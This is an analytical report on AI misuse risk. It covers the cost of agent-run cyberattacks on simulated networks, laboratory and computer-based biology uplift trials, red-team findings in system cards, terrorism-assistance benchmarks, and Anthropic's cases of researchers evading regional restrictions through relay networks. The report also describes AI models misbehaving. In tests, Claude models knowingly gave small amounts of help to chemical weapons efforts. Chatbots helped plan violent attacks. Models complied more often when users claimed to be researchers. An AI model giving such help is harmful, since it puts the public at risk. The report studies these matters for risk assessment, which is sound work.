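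In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. AISI also reports that this later version was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the range in one attempt in ten within 100 million tokens. Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months on this range.

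The $85 run didn't finish, so its price gives only a rough idea of the cost per success. If a model with the same running cost finished 3 attempts in 10, each success would cost at most about $280, and if it finished 1 in 10, at most $850. However, a more capable model could well cost more per token.

### Why the bill is so far below the list price

The Opus runs cost $85 per 100 million tokens. At the list price of the newer Opus 5.5, 100 million input tokens alone would cost $400. AISI doesn't explain the difference, but caching, the reuse of stored results described earlier, would account for most of it.

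An agent's token count consists mostly of text that the model has already processed. Take the earlier example of an agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each of 200 steps and rereads the whole record every time. It reads about 20 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. Suppose that the model wrote half of those itself. At the GPT-6 Sol rates given earlier, the bill without caching would be about $41. With caching, the provider charges $2.50 per million to store the new text and $0.20 per million to reread the old:

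- storing 200,000 new tokens costs $0.50
- rereading 19.9 million stored tokens costs $3.98
- writing 100,000 output tokens costs $1.00

The total is about $5.50, less than a seventh of the cost without caching. Five such stretches of work, with the agent summarising its record between them, would use about 100 million tokens and cost $27, compared with $206 without caching.

The discount reflects a real saving in computation. With 49 billion active parameters, as in the consultation example, the rule of thumb gives about 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens, or nearly eight hours on one H100 at 35% utilisation. But only about 1 million of those tokens are new, and processing them would take roughly half an hour, even if the chip managed only 3.5% utilisation while writing. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the stored record, which can be substantial when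 the record is long. Even with that work included, an agent run takes far less computation than its total token count suggests, so anyone using token counts to measure effort has to know which kind of token they are counting.

Caching works only if the beginning of the text stays the same from one step to the next. If the agent's software keeps deleting the oldest part of the record to make room, the provider has to process the rest again. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several agent programs on the same ten tasks, which involved finding flaws in real open-source software. With DeepSeek V4-Pro as the model, a program called OpenCode solved all ten for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. Another, which simply cut off old history, solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. Lu and colleagues suspect that cutting the history both lost useful information and wasted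 the benefit of caching, but their comparison can't separate these effects from other differences between the programs, and they ran each combination only once.

An attacker's cost therefore depends on skill as well as the model. Irregular similarly says of its own estimates that an expert with good tools could pay less than the testers did, and that someone who can't reproduce the testers' software would pay more.

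### Where a larger budget buys little

Spending more doesn't help much on some tasks. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 132 flaws in the rules of real applications, such as a missing check on who may see a document. They disguised the applications so that the models couldn't just recall a published flaw. The best agent, given 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, succeeded 23% of the time.

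Yang and colleagues then took ten flaws that no agent had found, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added two stronger models. Only 8 of the 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those eight finished within the old limits, so the larger budget can't explain those five. Four of the successes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the added models. In one failed attempt, the same model spent an hour and $27.62 testing ideas unrelated to the actual flaw.

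The result is only limited evidence against the value of large budgets. Providers' safeguards blocked 21 of the 160 attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test. Yang and colleagues also chose the ten flaws because every agent had already failed on them, which makes them an unusually hard sample. But their explanation of the failures is convincing. In the most common kind of failure, the agent never worked out which rule the application was supposed to enforce. Finding a flag confirms that an attack has succeeded, whereas a request that breaks an unstated rule can return the same "success" message as a legitimate one. An agent that hasn't identified the rule can therefore search for a long time without getting closer to the flaw.

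Results are similar for investigating an attack. Kassianik and colleagues had agents answer questions about two past break-ins by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra money mostly paid for more searches after the agent had missed the key piece of evidence.

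In ordinary software engineering, much of the gain from extra tokens comes early. AISI found a 25% improvement between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found little further gain beyond the limits that evaluators already use. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which agents fix problems in real code, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised the score by 0.3 percentage points. They caution that a different agent program might have made better use of the extra tokens.

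A more capable model can solve tasks that an older model would fail even with more tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If a model never solves a challenge, its cost per success is undefined, however much the tester spends. A new model can solve the same challenge at a cost that many people could afford.

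### Targets with no defenders

All the prices for simulated attacks come from tests on undefended networks. AISI's ranges have no security staff and no software that blocks an intruder, and the agent isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended business networks once it has access, but that the tests can't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

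A defender changes more than the price of each attempt. Cost per success assumes that the attacker can always try again, and Irregular warns that a failed attack on a real system may alert the defenders or close the route for good. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure has a probability *d* of being detected and ending the campaign. The chance of ever succeeding is then

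*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

For the challenge with a 1.7% success rate, an attacker who faced a 10% chance of detection after each failed attempt would have only about a 15% chance of succeeding, no matter how much they spent. With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the chance would be 94%. The success rate per attempt therefore matters much more than the cost per attempt when the target is monitored.

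Many attackers don't need a particular target. A criminal willing to break into any of a thousand small companies can be detected by most of them and still move on to the next. For that criminal, a few hundred dollars per success is roughly the right cost estimate, provided that the companies are as poorly defended as AISI's test networks.

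## Do people accomplish more with a model than without one?

Generating advice takes very little compute, but the advice may make no difference to what a person gets done. Researchers test this by giving a model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Most of the published experiments concern biology, where models helped novices greatly with hard questions on a computer but much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

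### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model. People who choose to use a model may already differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are better with computers, and that alone could make the model look helpful. Random assignment means that any initial differences between the groups are due to chance, and researchers can calculate how large a gap chance would usually produce. The group without a model normally keeps its internet access, so the baseline is web search rather than an older or free model.

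Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they pick a harmless task that requires similar skills. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) points out that even making components of a biological weapon to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Anyone applying the results to real misuse therefore has to judge how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

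Good trials choose the main outcome in advance, because someone who measures twenty things will probably find a difference between the groups on at least one by chance. The people grading the work shouldn't know which group it came from. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, since there is no placebo for one, and those without a chatbot may get discouraged.

Two well-known studies from 2024 tested written plans and answers, and neither involved laboratory work. RAND, an American think tank, found no significant difference between the biological attack plans that teams wrote with a model and without one. OpenAI gave tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The models in both studies are long out of date.

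### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the model group and 76 to the internet group.

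Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work. They attempted five tasks. The three "core" tasks were keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so participants had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

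The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. The internet group couldn't use any AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Couriers mixed samples from the two groups before passing them on, so the graders couldn't tell which group each sample came from.

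The main outcome in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group achieved this. The paper also gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Model and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
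| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The cell task came closest. If the models had no effect, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and was statistically significant. But people who stay to the end may differ from those who drop out, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. The model group also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner on average, which makes the cell result more convincing.

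The trial was too small to measure success at the whole sequence precisely. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were around 6%. At rates that low, if the model had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result.

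The trial provided good evidence against the large gain that forecasters expected. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with a model to 6.9 points better, which excludes the forecast improvement of 15 points. The trial doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, since the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Doubling a small success rate would add only a few points, so the two results are compatible.

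The overall result also depends on very few people. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, only about two people would have managed both, but five completed all three core tasks. The model group showed a similar pattern. A few unusually able participants probably accounted for most of the complete successes, and the comparison would look different if chance had put one or two of them in the other group.

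Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimate that a person with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 12% of people complete with the internet alone, a factor of 1.42 would raise the success rate to 17%. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but they chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

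The models seem more useful if we count partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into steps, and at 21 of the 22 steps a larger share of the model group got that far. But the steps aren't independent, so if a model helps more people get started, the group can stay ahead at every later step without further help. Their analysis of how far each person got still favours the model group on every task, with probabilities between 81% and 96%. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, but they didn't clearly help them finish.

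*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot (2025) that also compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone, using complete beginners. With about ten participants, the pilot could have detected only an enormous effect.

Active Site's trial left out or simplified several parts of a real attempt. Participants didn't have to buy equipment or set up a laboratory, the DNA task was simpler than it would often be in practice, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through to the end. A model might have helped with the missing parts, or a novice might have failed at them. The harmless virus was easier to make than a virus such as influenza. The 5.2% is therefore not an estimate of a novice's chance of making a pathogen.

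A senior author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says such a trial might understate what models can do, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them well and other companies can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Trials also go out of date quickly, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. It cost $1.9 million and needed a team of four for more than a year. He proposes running a trial about every six months and relying on cheaper tests in between.

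### How heavily participants used the models

People in the trial's model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or nearly 900 over 39 sessions. That is close to the 1,000 exchanges in the boiler example, the earlier estimate of how much computation advice takes. Individual totals ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. These totals appear to include only the models' output, not the earlier conversation reprocessed with each prompt. At the Opus 5.5 output rate, the heaviest user's 1.4 million tokens would cost $28.

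Participants who used the model more didn't clearly do better. Hong and colleagues checked this only for the cell task, because too few people succeeded at the later ones. Participants whose use was one standard deviation above average had 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is too wide to show that extra use made no difference. Amount of use also wasn't randomly assigned, and people who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking them. Participants had no shortage of tokens, so a bigger allowance would probably not have changed much.

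The way people used the models may have mattered more than how much they used them. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have analysed images of their cells or equipment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any individual model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

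### Wrong plans and failed experiments

The DNA task was the only one of the five in which the model group did worse. It begins with choosing a design and a method, which a person can do entirely on a computer before any hands-on work. A language model should be most useful at this planning stage.

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published a reanalysis of the model group's work, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to follow each person through the task. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis credited 56 of them with requesting the right ones. But many of the 56 had requested several options at once, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

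Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had the wrong design, and four more had the right design but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Appeared to have a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

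The recount changes the likely explanation for most of the failures. Forty-eight people requested materials and didn't succeed. The original figures suggested that 44 of them had planned correctly but failed at the hands-on work, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. According to the reanalysis, only 17 had a workable plan, and the other 31 would have failed however skilfully they worked.

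The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice about the plan. Joe Torres, an author of the original trial, similarly said in the Hindustan Times article that the models quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. The low success rate is therefore partly due to the models' answers rather than the participants' practical skills.

This matters for predicting future uplift because a better model can correct wrong advice for everyone at once, while each person has to acquire practical skill separately. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Torres also thinks newer models are less prone to such mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future trials could find more uplift as a result. This is plausible, but correct answers to old questions don't show that more people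 would finish the task. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

The 41% figure may overstate how many people would have succeeded if everyone had received correct advice, because the 29 people were not a random sample. Those who found a workable plan may have been more careful or persistent than the others, and the same qualities help in hands-on work. Using the last attempt also favours people who kept going until they found the right plan. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%", and they accept that people with the wrong plan might have failed later anyway.

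If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct ones and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 people, the group would have had about 25 successes (32% of all 77 people) instead of 12. If they had succeeded half as often, the total would have been about 18, or 24%. Researchers would have to give correct plans to randomly chosen people to find out which estimate is closer. The 41% is also imprecise, since 12 successes among 29 people are compatible with an underlying rate from about 26% to 59%.

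These counts cover only the model group. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but they used the measure that turned out to be too generous. Without the same recount for the internet group, it isn't clear whether the models' mistakes left people worse off than a search engine would have, or only cancelled out help that the models gave elsewhere.

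### Trials on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more uplift when the whole task was done on a computer. They used eight sets of biology questions and problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems. Each typically did one problem, either with models or without, and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

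Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while expert virologists scored 22%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so these results don't mean that a novice with a model can replace a virologist.

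Models working alone often did better than novices who could use them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with access to models. Presumably the novices sometimes asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. A trial of novices can therefore understate how much models could help someone who uses them well, as the METR post also argues about laboratory trials.

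Models gave no measurable advantage on a long virology design problem, where participants scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the research paper that the problem was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests, so the result is hard to interpret. But their explanation fits the earlier point that a model adds less when people already have the best source.

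The study has weaknesses as evidence about people in general. The ten participants in the written tasks followed a fixed alternating pattern instead of a random one. With only ten people, we could learn little about how uplift varies between people, even from thousands of answers. Some participants had tested language models before. Nearly 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, although some may have had trouble without mentioning it.

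This study and Active Site's used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference in uplift. A more likely reason is that in a written test the model's answer is the finished product, so a novice can copy a correct answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help.

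Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, according to the Brazilian news site Último Segundo. People who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher than those with only the internet, and made fewer errors that expert graders considered serious. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic had found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance on basic biology procedures. After the planning trial, the company introduced stronger protections for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

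A model can improve a plan without improving its chance of success. If every plan contains at least one fatal error, removing other errors can raise the average score while the chance of success stays at zero. Something like this happened in later tests of Anthropic's models with PhD-level biologists. The article in Hindustan Times reports that Mythos and Opus helped them work faster and write better protocols than colleagues who had only the internet, but all the protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail in practice.

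It is also unclear who gains most from using a model. An expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, but has less to learn. Torres says researchers still lack good data on whether models help experienced laboratory workers more than people skilled at using AI. The METR post calls for trials with expert teams, which would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

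### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, such as a practised hand movement or a sense that an experiment is going wrong. If making a biological weapon depends on it, written advice is of limited help. Researchers disagree about how strong this barrier is.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, argues that producing a working virus is much harder than it looks from a recipe. A textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, says a person who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Torres thinks the Active Site results should reduce concern about people with no scientific background.

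Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure reliably or recognise common problems takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to work out why an experiment failed in a way that nobody has documented, can take years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

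Jia and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that basic skills are common: the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the roughly 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. These figures show that many people can learn to work in a laboratory, but most of them had teachers, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

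The Active Site trial gives each side some support. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or a model, and five people completed all the core tasks that way. This fits the claim that beginners can pick up basic skills fairly quickly. But of the 29 people in the model group who had a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still failed at it, so correcting the models' advice would not have removed every obstacle.

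The trial can't show whether those 17 people faced a lasting barrier or ran out of time. They had the equivalent of four full-time weeks, which is at the low end of what Jia and colleagues allow for carrying out a procedure reliably. Someone planning an attack might be willing to practise for a year. If success rates kept rising in a longer trial, that would suggest that tacit knowledge mainly causes delay, at least for the skills in these tasks.

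Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is convincing for the mid-2025 models, since many participants acted on wrong advice without noticing. But the objection is weaker if models are wrong less often. Suppose a plan involves ten decisions, and a novice follows the model on all of them. If the model is right 80% of the time, independently for each decision, the whole plan is correct only 11% of the time. With 95% accuracy, the plan is correct 60% of the time. With 99% accuracy, it is correct 90% of the time, so a novice who can't judge the advice would usually do well by following it.

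This calculation covers only decisions that a person can make from a description. It doesn't apply to someone whose hands are unsteady, or who fails to mention the detail that would have revealed the problem. Jia and colleagues' claim that basic skills are enough is the hardest part of their case to test, because researchers can't run the dangerous experiment. The harmless virus in the Active Site trial is a poor substitute, since a virus that is harder to make might require much more of the judgement that Imperiale has in mind.

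### Controlled comparisons in cybersecurity

Controlled comparisons of people with and without a model are rarer in cybersecurity. Meta ran one in 2024 for CyberSecEval 3, its set of tests of AI security risks. Sixty-two employees, about half of them offensive security specialists, attempted one hacking exercise using only the internet, then another using both the internet and Llama-3-405B. The model made no statistically significant difference.

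Meta's test was weaker than a randomised trial because everyone worked without the model first and then with it. Any improvement in the second exercise could have come from practice, and tiredness could have hidden a benefit from the model. The model is also more than two years old and far less capable than those that have since completed AISI's simulated attacks.

A new trial of the same design would also miss much of what has changed. Meta tested whether advice made people better at hacking, but agents can now do much of the hacking themselves. To measure how much agents help novices, researchers would have to compare what novices achieve by directing agents with what they achieve using existing hacking tools. The AISI and Irregular tests don't measure this, because specialists set up the agents and chose the targets.

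## What have red teams and records of real misuse found?

Laboratory trials are so slow and expensive that developers rarely have results from one when they decide whether to release a model. They mostly rely on red teams, groups of specialists who try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge what they received. After release, developers can also examine how customers use the model.

### What a red team can measure

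Red teams test models with safeguards on to see what they will supply to someone who asks, and with safeguards off to see what they could supply if someone defeated the safeguards or stole the model. The two results can differ a lot, because a model may be able to do a task but refuse, or agree to help and then give useless advice.

Unlike a trial, neither test shows whether a person would succeed. A red teamer reads the model's answers and estimates how much they would help. An expert asks better questions than most attackers would and catches more of the model's mistakes, so a red team may overstate how much the model would help a novice. But red teams often work for only hours or days, so they may also miss things that a patient attacker could find over months.

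### Expert assessments of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic published a detailed assessment of this kind in June 2026, in the system card (the testing and safety report a developer issues with a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while vetted users can get access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities.

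Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the few specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing a new one.

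Anthropic couldn't say with confidence whether Mythos 5 crosses CB-1, so it applies the protections that threshold requires. It concluded that the model does not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". The model is still too weak at open-ended ideas, and at recovering from serious mistakes, to replace most world-class experts.

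These conclusions are compatible because CB-2 is about whether the model can replace experts. A team that already has the right specialist could work much faster with the model without the model crossing that threshold. Someone who read only that Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold for new weapons would miss most of Anthropic's concern.

The strongest evidence on CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

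Six pairs are too few to establish that. If all the pairs were equally good, generalists would take both of the top two places 20% of the time. If each specialist pair were twice as likely as each generalist pair to come first, and likewise for second place, this would still happen about 8% of the time. The result is therefore only 2.4 times as likely if the pairs were equally good as it is if specialists had that advantage. Every pair had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, but nobody measured this.

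In a chemistry exercise, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, with most ratings in the moderate range. Because the internet-only group had just three people, one unusually strong or weak chemist in it could change the comparison a lot.

The chemistry testers also found arithmetic errors, over-optimistic plans, and estimates that changed when they asked again. The model presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, and testers could tell them apart only by working out the figures themselves. Unlike a specialist, a novice usually can't do this, which is Ouagrham-Gormley's point about people who need a model's advice.

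Biology red teamers said the model made expert research faster and broader, and two rated it at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist. They judged that most of the attack scenarios they had developed with it were feasible, but they were assessing their own work, and nobody could test the scenarios.

Anthropic also distinguished between novices and experts in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5. It judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but it was unsure how much the model would speed up people who already had expertise. The published laboratory trials have tested novices, so most evidence about experts still comes from small exercises and expert opinion.

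### How models respond to people planning attacks

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer. In some of these tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons.

System cards contain less about terrorism in general. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and that Anthropic used extremism as a red-teaming scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defines extremism in those cards. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

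The organisation Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a benchmark on this subject at the United Nations in July 2026. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and the testers graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each test was a single written question with no follow-up, in which the testers stated an aim of causing harm, stated no aim, or claimed to be doing research.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. About a third of responses gave meaningful help with weapons or attack planning, beyond what the testers could find through equivalent web searches. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or using AI agents to plan and operate.

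The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Some of that gap is hard to avoid, because a real researcher would give the same explanation and a model that sees only one message has little else to judge by.

Tech Against Terrorism treats the assistance rates as lower bounds, since a real user can rephrase a question after a refusal. That is reasonable for any single model, but an average across models is harder to interpret. The 27 models included two whose safety training outsiders had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model was asked the same number of questions, leaving out those two would raise the rate of full refusals from 57% to about 61%. An attacker who can try several models also wouldn't pick one at random, so the risk depends mostly on the most compliant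 model that is capable enough to be useful.

Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot, so the ranking did not separate open models from closed ones. In separate tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers posed as people planning violence and also found large differences between products. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. In both sets of tests, the researchers graded text, and nobody tried to act on it.

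### Kimi K3's safeguards

Kimi K3 is the open-weight model that finished AISI's simulated attack in one attempt in ten. In the joint British and American assessment of the model, testers asked it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and to attack simulated networks. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting either. NIST gives no refusal rate, and the finding applies only to cybersecurity.

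The assessment also doesn't show that American models would have behaved better. The testers switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, so it contains no direct comparison with the versions the public can use.

Kimi K3 didn't refuse to help, but it was considerably less capable than the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, while The Decoder reports an average of 76% for those models. They achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which can give an attacker control of the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. An attacker in July 2026 thus had to choose between a weaker model that didn't refuse and stronger ones with safeguards to get past.

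### Weapons-related research on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic withholds the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

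| Subject of the research | Who used Claude | Amount of use | What exposed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Researchers linked to a platform with dozens of life-science users | No figure | Content, then the institution involved |
| Avian influenza | One researcher outside the US | Thousands of messages over several weeks | Anthropic doesn't specify |
| Orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family | One customer of a reseller | About an hour | Probably the reseller's links to banned accounts |
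| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | No figure | Probably access from an unsupported region |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | No figure | Probably access from an unsupported region |

The order of events is clear only in the first case. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application involving work at a military research institute. The combination of subject and institution prompted Anthropic to investigate. It found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days.

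The three entries marked "probably" are inferences. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to infrastructure that a banned group of accounts also used, but doesn't say whether this is how it first noticed the reseller. In the venom and toxin cases, it says it banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, but it may have found them another way.

Anthropic doesn't mention volume as what triggered detection in any of the five cases. The reseller sent tens of thousands of messages within days, but it served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a volume alarm would have flagged the reseller but not the virus research.

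That customer's own usage was small. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, in about an hour. Writing 100 tokens a second without a pause, it would have produced 360,000 tokens, worth about $7 at the output price of the newer Opus 5.5, plus the cost of input. The avian influenza researcher used more, but even 5,000 exchanges at 12 cents each, the price in the earlier consultation example, would cost $600, which is less than many ordinary businesses spend.

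The amount of help varied just as much and didn't rise with the number of messages. The avian influenza researcher could get answers only from Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that help to be mainly clerical, despite the thousands of messages. The help with the one-hour grant application covered much more of the scientific work, and the classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus. They also allowed most of the venom and toxin research. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the venom and toxin researchers were trained scientists working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

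It is unclear whether any of this was weapons work, so it would be a mistake to count these cases as five attempts to make biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who notes that all the pathogens are current public health threats and that the US military also funds infectious disease research. He would want to know about the researchers' publications and funding, and whether there is other evidence of a weapons programme. The scientists' concealment might indicate one, or they might just have wanted the best available tools. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

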